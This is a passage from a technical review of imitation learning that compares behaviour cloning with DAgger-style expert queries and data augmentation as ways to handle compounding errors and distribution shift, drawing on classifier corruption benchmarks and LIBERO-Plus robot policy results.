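Their argument measures error over whole rollouts. Let ρ be the probability that the policy disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in a rollout. The policy's rollout and the expert's are the same until the first disagreement, so ρ has the same value whichever is acting, and the proof avoids the usual penalty for moving from the expert's states to the policy's. If the total reward for a rollout lies between 0 and R, the policy's expected reward is at most Rρ below the expert's. In the earlier example, a 1% error per step gives a ρ of 63% over 100 steps, so the policy was already poor by this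 measure.

Training with the logarithmic loss, the −log π(a | o) that behaviour cloning already minimises, keeps ρ small. A single demonstration gives evidence against any policy that would disagree anywhere along it, so a longer demonstration offers more chances to catch a bad policy. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

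J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J now stands for expected reward instead of cost. The length of the task doesn't appear. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that there are a million candidate policies, and that δ is 5%. About 1,400 demonstrations then guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 1,000. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length, and the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of candidates, no method that queries the expert can improve on this rate across the board.

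The result holds only if the expert's own policy is among the candidates. Otherwise, some error per step remains however many demonstrations there are, and in general the task length multiplies it again. The result also requires one set of parameters to serve every step of the task, as in nearly all practical systems. With a separate policy for each step, cloning goes back to quadratic growth and DAgger can do better. If the expert acts randomly and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow quadratically with task length, but this worst case applies to online methods too.

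Human demonstrators often break the requirement about candidates, because they see and feel more than the robot's cameras record. The kart is probably an example, since a linear function of a few hundred pixels is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering. That may be why DAgger helped so much there. Foster and colleagues' experiments satisfy the requirement by design, because the expert and learner share a network architecture. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

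They also construct problems where asking the expert helps for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In one two-step task, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the right correction at the second step is simple. DAgger can ignore the first action and learn the correction from a few episodes, while methods limited to recordings must learn the complicated action. For example, people may approach a mug from many angles for reasons that are hard to model, but how to grasp it from wherever the gripper ends up may be easy to learn. In another construction, asking the expert what to do in one state it never visits would immediately reveal which of two policies it follows. DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't look for that state, but a learner that deliberately goes there can solve the problem in a few episodes.

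### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof depends on the policy matching the expert's action exactly, which makes sense for pressing a button. But a robot arm's commands are real numbers, and a learned policy's commands almost always differ slightly from the expert's. So ρ is 100% for practically every policy, however close its actions are to the expert's.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these tiny errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They construct a family of problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the dynamics are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. In the worst case, the error during an execution of T steps is still at least proportional to 1.05^T times the achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling.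 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The difficulty comes from not knowing the dynamics. Suppose the learner has one of two possible robots, and the demonstrations don't reveal which. Each robot has its own expert, who keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both robots, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore risks amplifying its own small errors on one of the two robots.

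This is a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. The walking task in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions. The worst-case result covers only "simple" policies, which are smooth, depend only on the current state, and add the same randomness in every state. Many robot policies instead predict a chunk of several actions and carry them out before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks remove the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. A robot arm usually meets this condition when the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. The chunks can be short, because the required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

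*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a theoretical case in which errors compound as 2^T and proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces this growth. A policy that acts with a delay gets exactly the same reduction as one that uses chunks, so at least part of the benefit comes from not reacting instantly to the latest deviation. This benefit requires no extra human labels.

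Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the dynamics may be unstable, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Avoiding it requires different data, which can come from DAgger or from adding noise during demonstration. They also find that plain cloning works when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. The theory therefore strongly supports recording recoveries, but gives weaker support for having a person supervise the policy's own rollouts.

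### Demonstrators who slip

Queries have a different advantage because people make mistakes while demonstrating. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) assumes that the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise slips. The learner's goal is to match what the demonstrator would achieve without slips.

With recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2), where η is the demonstrator's slip rate per step and T is the number of steps. The late stages of a slip-free attempt may appear only in recordings without a slip so far, and those become rarer as the task gets longer. For 100 steps, a 1% slip rate multiplies the requirement by less than 3, but a 10% rate multiplies it by about 46,000. If the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the states it reaches, a slip spoils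 one label and doesn't change where the robot goes next. Sriraman and colleagues give such an algorithm, for which the number of rounds grows with the square of T and a 10% slip rate multiplies it by only about 1.2.

That algorithm must be given how often and in what way the demonstrator slips, which a robot's designer usually wouldn't know. They show that it can work without this information if the intended actions are deterministic and slips are not too frequent. Their experiments use arithmetic and school mathematics problems with artificially unreliable teachers, so it is unclear how well the result transfers to people steering robots.

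Slips do harm even though added noise helps, because a slip puts the wrong action in the dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the disturbance happens after the person has chosen an action, so the dataset still stores the right choice.

### When extra information makes a policy worse

A policy that has learned the wrong rule can also make only small errors on the demonstrator's path. In de Haan and colleagues' work on causal confusion, letting the policy see a dashboard with a brake light can make the car drive worse than covering the dashboard, even though the view adds information.

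Suppose the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier, and a recording of 1,000 steps contains two spells of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first step of each spell and on the first step after it, which makes four errors, or an error rate of 0.4%. A policy that watches the road for pedestrians might well have a higher error rate on the same recording, so training can favour the light. Testing on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same pattern. But on the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

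An expert who labels the states the policy itself reaches exposes this error at once. If a pedestrian is in view for 50 steps while the light is off, the expert labels all 50 steps "brake", and the rule is wrong every time. With further training on these labels, the policy has to use the road instead of the light. Augmentation could do the same by randomly switching the light on and off in the recorded images, but only if the designer already suspects that the policy relies on the light.

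De Haan and colleagues' method is more selective because it queries only states where the candidate policies disagree. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, one answer is enough to distinguish "watch the road" from "copy the light". A query about an empty road with the light off would not help, because both policies would do the same thing. Trial runs can also help, as they did on the Atari games.

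### Changes after the labelling ends

All of these guarantees compare a policy with an expert in one unchanging system. In Ross and colleagues' bound, ε is the error on states that the policy reaches under the dynamics in which the expert labelled it. If the owner later buys glass mugs, the original labels don't limit the error rate on the new images, which could be as high as 100%. Mistakes can also have different consequences, since a nudge that took five steps to correct with a ceramic mug may break a glass one.

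DAgger's proof doesn't cover such changes, although it relies on online learning theory, which allows the learning problem to vary from round to round, even adversarially. In DAgger, that variation comes from the policy changing and visiting new states. The theory compares the policies with the best single policy on the states collected during those rounds, so the comparison leaves out a mug that arrives after the last round. Adding noise during demonstration has the same limit, since it adds states close to the expert's path in the original setting.

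The owner can start labelling again once the glass mugs arrive, and the DAgger bound then applies to the new kitchen. But the bound applies as if the robot were starting from scratch, so it gives no estimate of how much the old corrections reduce the number of new corrections it needs.

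## Image-classifier experiments: augmentation helps on shifts that resemble it

Image classifiers give the cleanest test of how far the benefits of augmentation extend. A classifier takes one picture and outputs one label, so its mistakes can't change the next picture. A program can apply the same shift to every test image, and blur or noise rarely changes the correct label, so the action-preservation condition nearly always holds. Training also takes little compute. Mintun and colleagues trained each of their small networks in at most about an hour on one graphics processor, so they could train hundreds with different augmentations and see which ones helped.

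Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, corrupt the test images in 15 ways, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

### Gains on one corruption, losses on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on images with a single kind of distortion. These networks consistently beat human observers on the distortion they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

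Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to noise they hadn't seen. When Geirhos and colleagues trained on every distortion except one kind of noise, accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 had a much better outcome. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, also left one corruption at a time out of training, and accuracy on the missing corruption was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases. For shot noise, the grain of a dimly lit photograph, it rose from 68% to 93%. The other kinds of noise still in the training data probably helped, but the 2018 experiment also trained on other kinds of noise. The older test may have been harder, since it removed the colour and most of the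 contrast before adding uniform noise.

Augmentation can also lower accuracy on some corruptions. Yin and colleagues compared ordinary training with Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds independent random noise to every pixel, and with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of many transformations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Changed contrast | All 15 corruptions |
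|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by 6 percentage points but lowered accuracy under changed contrast by 25 points. Yin and colleagues explain this by spatial frequency. Noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so the network learns to rely instead on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

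Training on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog reduced accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%. Training on one change therefore doesn't always help with another, even when the two are similar by a reasonable measure such as frequency profile.

AutoAugment avoided most of these losses and raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes brightness and contrast corruptions.

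### Measuring resemblance

Removing the operations that the augmentations and the test share may not be enough to make the test fair. In one experiment by Mintun and colleagues, none of the augmentations included motion blur, but geometric ones, such as shifting the image sideways, still greatly reduced the error on motion-blurred images. Colour changes didn't help. The software blends several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur.

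To test whether such resemblances matter in general, they built augmentation schemes from nine transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour. Including or excluding each one gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and compared the network's error on every corruption with a measure of how closely the scheme resembled that corruption.

The measure uses a separate network, trained without any of the nine transformations. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, f̂(x). A transformation t is then described by the average change it makes to those numbers:

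f(t) = E_x [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme p_a and a corruption p_c is

d_MSD(p_a, p_c) = min_{a∈A} ‖ f(a) − E_{c∼p_c}[f(c)] ‖

where A is a sample of transformations from the scheme, 100,000 of them in the experiments, and E_{c∼p_c}[f(c)] is the average description of the corruption. In words, the measure is the distance from a typical example of the corruption to the closest augmentation in the sample.

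Using the closest augmentation makes sense because networks can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which inserts extreme pixel values. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise made up almost none of the mixture. The distance between the averages grew steadily as the share of noise fell, so a prediction based on it would have wrongly shown error rising gradually.

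Minimal sample distance predicted error well for most corruptions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was much lower for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Brightness may have had the lowest correlation because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the network's features represent it poorly.

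These correlations alone don't prove that resemblance reduces error. A broader scheme has more chances to produce a close match, so breadth could explain both the short distance and the low error. However, the effect of each added augmentation depended on the corruption. Adding solarization, which creates bright pixels, moved schemes closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts did the opposite.

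An experiment by Mintun and colleagues gives more direct evidence that resemblance matters. They sampled 100,000 transformations from AugMix, a scheme that blends several altered copies of an image, and trained networks on small subsets of them. Training on about 1,000 random transformations worked as well as the full scheme. Choosing about 100 that were closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by around 1 percentage point, while choosing the most dissimilar ones lowered it by around 5 points. A designer can therefore add many other augmentations to the useful ones and lose little accuracy, so broad schemes are attractive when nobody knows which shift is coming.

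Broad augmentation can have drawbacks. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) shows that random augmentations can conflict and distort what a network has learned, much as learning a new task can make it forget an old one. Reducing this forgetting improved generalization in the paper's tests.

### Corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

If resemblance explains much of the success on standard benchmarks, augmentation should help less on corruptions that resemble nothing in them. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 farthest from the standard ones, separately for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They matched the difficulty for an ordinary network and fixed the selection method before seeing how any augmentation scheme performed. The error rates were:

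| Training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered artistic style) | – | – | 52.4% | 55.8% |
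| ANT (learned noise) | – | – | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment (altered internal image features) | – | – | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | – | – | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Every augmentation scheme did worse on the dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones, but still better on average than ordinary training. On ImageNet, AugMix's improvement fell from 8.9 points to 5.3, and Patch Gaussian's fell from 8.8 to 1.1. Five other models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, and three of them did better on the dissimilar corruptions, so those corruptions weren't simply harder.

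The average error depends heavily on which corruptions are in the test. Without two of the ten ImageNet corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had almost the same average error as ordinary training, at 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%. AugMix still helped, with an error of 54.3%. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised the error on chromatic aberration, which separates the colours at edges, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

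One explanation for the remaining benefit is that augmentation makes a network less sensitive to small changes of any kind. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a bound on the error under a new distribution, and this bound can tighten when augmentation covers a wider area around each original image. They also find that schemes that produce many examples close to the originals, such as AugMix, tend to improve robustness more consistently.

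However, their bound also includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions. If the two don't overlap, that term equals 1, the highest possible error rate. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some general benefit, but no guarantee for a completely new kind of image.

### From edited images to real photographs

Edited images are only a substitute for the shifts that cameras meet in the world. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new collections of unedited photographs. Better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so they measured "effective robustness":

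ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted-test accuracy of standard models with the same ordinary accuracy. A positive ρ means that f is more accurate on the shifted test than those standard models.

Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs meant to reproduce the original test set. Most augmentation methods gave little or no benefit on such natural shifts. The main approach that did help was training on much larger and more varied datasets, but even the best model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

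Augmentation did better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. Mintun and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps on real shifts that look similar to it and fails on others. This would explain why the results differ, but they didn't test the explanation on real shifts.

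More recent work on road scenes fits this suggestion. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models that label every pixel of an image. Performance on synthetic snow had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in real snow, but the correlation was only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes. Average performance across all the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with performance in real conditions, much higher than the 0.24 on ImageNetV2. However, Agnihotri and colleagues didn't adjust for each model's performance on clear images, so part of the correlation may just reflect overall model quality.

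### Models trained on web images

Training on large web datasets has changed what the old benchmarks measure. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web images already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. A model may now score well on ImageNet-C because it has seen similar corruptions in training rather than because it can handle new ones. This makes it harder to interpret the results of *DINOv3* (2025), which reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compares. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models cope fairly well with many common corruptions, and suggests that their training data explain this.

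Models trained on web data are not all equally robust. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), very mild noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to chance on a task of recognizing people, while CLIP and SigLIP remained robust.

To test large models on unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with image patches that look like stickers. A large web-trained model classified 99.8% of clean images correctly, but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of images with stickers. Further training on images with the same distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on images with stickers, with almost no loss on clean images.

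This result confirms the older finding that augmentation helps greatly when it includes the exact shift. It also shows that a designer who knows the shift can get this benefit without a person correcting the model, because software can apply the distortion to labeled images.

Models compare better with humans than they did in 2018, though. The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the new distortions. Picking the best performer for each distortion somewhat favours the larger group, but the result is still good evidence that broad training can make models robust to unfamiliar images.

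Augmentation is still standard alongside these larger datasets, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach that consistently improves corruption robustness. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by combining generated images with changes of artistic style. Their method worked well with some existing augmentations but not with others. The CIFAR-10-C result doesn't show how the method would perform on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark.

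Some researchers now try to separate general robustness from gains that arise because the training augmentations resemble the test shifts. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) studies software for spotting defective objects, and trains a second version without the zoom and brightness changes that overlap with its tests. It bases its claims about robustness on that version, but acknowledges that the remaining blur and noise augmentations may also contribute.

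### From labels to actions

These results may not carry over to a policy that takes a sequence of actions. AugMix's error on CIFAR-10 was 11.1% on standard corruptions and 16.0% on dissimilar ones. If a task needed ten correct labels in a row and the errors were independent, the success rate would be 31% on standard corruptions and 17% on dissimilar ones. A real robot may do better because it can look again and recover, or worse because its errors can compound.

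A classifier can also ignore information that a robot needs, such as an object's position. The sideways shifts that protected classifiers against motion blur could therefore teach a robot the wrong movement, unless the shifts are tiny or the software also corrects the action.

Image corruptions also omit many changes that robot benchmarks include, such as a heavier mug or a new shape. Gao and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between visual and other changes, so success on corrupted photographs is weak evidence that a policy will handle these other changes.

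## Robot and game policies: augmentation tested shift by shift

Image-classifier experiments mostly cover changes in appearance, while tests on policies can also include changes that require the agent to move differently. The most informative tests change one factor at a time, because they show whether augmentation helps only with changes that resemble the augmentation.

### From faster learning to robustness

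Augmentation became popular in visual reinforcement learning largely as a way to learn from fewer trials. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which applies random crops and similar edits to the camera images and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. DrQ, from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020), shifts each image by a few pixels and averages the network's reward predictions over several shifted copies. In most tests of these methods, the simulator looked the same in training and evaluation, so the gains mainly showed faster learning.

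Stronger edits, such as blending in an unrelated photograph, can teach a policy to ignore the background, but they can also destabilise training. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the network predicts future reward and trains on targets computed partly from its own predictions. If strong edits make the predictions erratic, the targets become erratic too. SVEA (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) computes the targets from images without the strong edits and uses the edited images only for the predictions trained to match those targets. The paper tests it with new colours and moving video backgrounds, which are fairly similar to the edits.

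Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because its target is the recorded action. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it still benefits from the extra machinery used in reinforcement learning. They tried SODA, which trains a network to produce similar features for an image and its edited copy. Training directly on the edited images worked at least as well. Under new backgrounds and distracting objects, success fell 24 percentage points below the unshifted baseline with direct training and 28 points below it with SODA.

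### Seven shifts on one benchmark

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest shift-by-shift test. It starts from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, and applies seven kinds of change to 40 of those tasks. It tests ten vision-language-action models, including the open-source model OpenVLA and four of its descendants. The table gives success rates, with the changes ordered by the average across the ten models.

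| Change | What varies | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | 67.5% | 92.4% |
| Instruction | Wording | 65.3% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 61.0% | 85.8% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 60.9% | 77.1% |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and glass-like distortion | 50.8% | 76.7% |
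| Starting pose | The arm's initial joint angles | 30.5% | 37.2% |
| Camera view | Distance, position and angle | 28.5% | 59.7% |

New textures hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, but a new starting pose made it fail nearly two-thirds of the time. A new starting pose changes the movement the robot has to make, so a policy that has memorised one path from one place will miss the object. A new camera view leaves the correct movement the same but changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room.

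The ranking also depends on how large each change was, and no common scale exists for comparing a 60-degree camera movement with a brick-patterned wall. Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations as modest, but some doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene. The low camera scores therefore show that these models fail under large changes of view, and a slightly bumped camera might do much less harm.

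A second camera can also provide robustness without augmentation. OpenVLA-OFT normally receives images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, and the camera test moves only the fixed one. A version trained without the wrist camera did almost as well on the original tasks (95.3%) but succeeded only 16.8% of the time under new camera views. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the fixed camera, and three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to almost zero.

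The layout score combines two changes. For several models, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced success only slightly, while moving the target object reduced it sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised where the target usually was. Recolouring the target wouldn't correct this, because every recoloured copy would show the object in the same place.

### Robustness from ignoring the instruction

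The models performed fairly well with reworded instructions, but this may be because the instructions had little effect on what they did. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then named a different object in the same scene, and success fell to nearly zero because the robot usually went on with the task it had learned there. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when they asked for butter.

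The policy had learned to ignore the instruction, even though the task depends on it. If each training scene nearly always comes with the same task, the policy can predict the action from the image alone, and ordinary training does little to make it use the words. Rewriting the instruction in a hundred ways wouldn't change that. Pairing one scene with different instructions and different actions would, but this goes beyond simple augmentation because it requires new actions.

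A small drop in performance under a change that shouldn't affect the action is a good sign only if the policy still responds to changes that should affect it. For example, a policy that ignores its instructions and always picks up the soup will look robust on a test that always asks for soup.

### Training on the perturbed scenes

Fei and colleagues also used their software to generate training data. They replayed the recorded actions from LIBERO in altered scenes and kept the successful attempts, which gave them over 20,000 new demonstrations. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these for another 100,000 steps. The table gives its success rates on the final benchmark of 10,030 tasks, which excludes tasks that all or most models solved.

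| Change | Included in the new training data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Starting pose | No | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% |

The 37-point gain on camera views shows how effective augmentation can be when it covers the test shift. The training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees, so we can't infer from this gain how the policy would handle an unfamiliar kind of view. The training textures and noise settings also changed the same properties as the test versions, though they weren't exact copies.

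The new data didn't vary the starting pose, and after training the policy still failed about 70% of the time when it changed. Replaying the recorded movements from another starting pose would generally take the gripper to the wrong place, so the software would have to compute a new path. Fei and colleagues left out demonstrations with moved target objects because they couldn't generate those trajectories reliably.

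Success from new starting poses rose by 8.6 points, even without relevant examples. The gain could come from more varied data in general or from the additional training. A control model trained for another 100,000 steps on the original demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations, but Fei and colleagues don't report one. Additional training could also have contributed to the gains on the other shifts, although more training on the original camera view is unlikely to explain a 37-point gain on new views.

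### Two changes at once

A real kitchen may differ from the factory in several ways at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs drawn from six of the changes, leaving out the instruction. Let s₀ be the success rate without any change, s_A and s_B the rates under changes A and B, and s_AB the rate under both. If each change multiplied the chance of success by a fixed factor, we would expect

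s_AB = s_A s_B / s₀

The measured success rates were 85.75% with new backgrounds and 57.3% with new camera views. Taking the earlier 97.1% as s₀, the formula predicts 50.6% for the two shifts combined, but the measured rate was 37.7%. For a new camera view combined with a new starting pose, the formula predicts 23.1%, and the measured rate was 19.05%.

Fei and colleagues measure the interaction with a covariance among successful trials, which is negative exactly when s_AB falls below the value in the formula. It was negative for all 15 pairs, and statistically significant at the 5% level for 12 of them. This is striking because differences in task difficulty would push the combined success rate above the prediction, since policies would tend to succeed on the easier tasks under both changes.

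One possible reason is that the policy has several cues for an object's position and can lose one without failing. For example, a familiar table edge may help it locate the mug when the camera has moved, but not when the table has changed too. Whatever the reason, a designer can't estimate performance in a new kitchen from separate tests of lighting, background and camera position.

### Newer models on the same tests

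By October 2026, newer models had raised the scores considerably. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists results for several of them, including these five:

| Model | Camera view | Starting pose | Image noise | Object layout | Background | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.4% | 77.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 60.4% | 67.9% | 86.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 80.5% |
| VLA-JEPA | 64.2% | 67.7% | 65.8% | 83.9% | 93.4% | 77.9% |
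| HoloBrain0-GD | 65.5% | 58.2% | 66.9% | 79.5% | 90.3% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 23.4% | 89.7% | 62.7% | 71.8% | 96.0% | 71.4% |

Camera view is now the hardest change for four of these five models, and starting pose is the hardest for the fifth. All five succeed against new backgrounds at least 90% of the time. X-VLA is the best from new starting poses but by far the worst under new camera views. This fits the near-zero correlation that Gao and colleagues found between categories of change.

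Most of these models had extensive pretraining, which may well have included many camera positions and starting poses, so these shifts may not be new for them.

*ΔWAM* reaches 87.8% overall by changing what the policy learns from its recordings. The policy is a world action model, which predicts future video as well as actions. Most of each future frame, such as the wall behind the robot, is the same as in the current one, so a model can predict it well without learning what its actions do. The method first makes the model predict only how the scene will differ from the current frame. It then makes eight small changes to each recorded action sequence and uses a separate video model to predict what would happen. Training gives extra weight to errors where the predicted futures differ, because the action matters there.

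Like augmentation, this method aims to make the policy less dependent on irrelevant scenery, but nobody has to list the irrelevant features beforehand. It far outperformed Fast-WAM, the model whose design it follows, which scored 51.5%. However, it also trained on 100 hours of additional robot video and used a large separate model, so the new objective may not explain the whole gain. Its lead over π0.5 is only about 2 points.

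Small differences between published scores deserve little trust. ΔWAM's table includes two results for π0, an earlier model. The original result was 53.6% overall and 13.8% under new camera views, while a rerun gave 69.4% and 61.0%. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ties each score to a specific combination of trained model, training recipe, robot interface and test software. The gap between the two π0 results is a good reason to do so, because it is larger than many reported improvements.

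The overall score also depends on how many test variants each category has, because, as Ma and colleagues explain, it counts every variant equally. LIBERO-Plus has 1,599 tasks with new camera views and 1,076 with new backgrounds, so the camera category counts about one and a half times as much. The separate category scores are more useful to a designer who knows that a robot's camera will stay fixed.

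### Replacing the background

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, focus on the changes that image editing can cover. For each task, a person draws boxes around the relevant objects in a single frame, which takes about a minute by the researchers' informal estimate. Software finds the same objects in the other recordings and tracks their outlines. It then pastes the robot and these objects onto a new background:

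I_aug = M · I + (1 − M) · I_bg

Here I is the recorded image, I_bg is a generated background, and M is a mask that equals 1 on the robot and relevant objects and 0 elsewhere. The recorded action stays the same. Training also includes a contrastive loss, which encourages the network to give the same object similar representations across images and to give different objects distinct ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three of the LIBERO-Plus changes. They compared it with RoboEngine, the earlier augmentation method that Tandon and colleagues also used as a baseline.

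| Change | No augmentation | RoboEngine | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 74.5% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Distracting objects | 86.0% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Lighting | 78.9% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Average | 79.8% | 86.8% | 93.3% |

Only the background test directly matched the augmentation. The added objects were new, but they also appear outside the mask, where the policy has learned to ignore the contents. New lighting differs more from the augmentation because it changes the appearance of the target and the robot, which RoboAug leaves untouched. RoboAug removed about 93% of the failures with distracting objects, 66% with new backgrounds and 51% with new lighting. This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond the edited feature, although the contrastive loss may have contributed.

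The 93.3% average excludes camera views and starting poses, the two changes that hurt performance most in Fei and colleagues' tests. Success rates were also much lower on physical robots. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task and 250 generated ones, then tested them with new backgrounds, new lighting and three distracting objects at once. Average success over five tasks rose from 9% to 47% on one robot, from 16% to 60% on another and from 19% to 67% on a humanoid.

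On the first robot, the augmented policies succeeded 68% of the time with only the background changed and 57% with ten distracting objects. Results varied greatly between tasks. On a bowl-stacking task with a second robot, success stayed at 90% as distracting objects increased from zero to ten.

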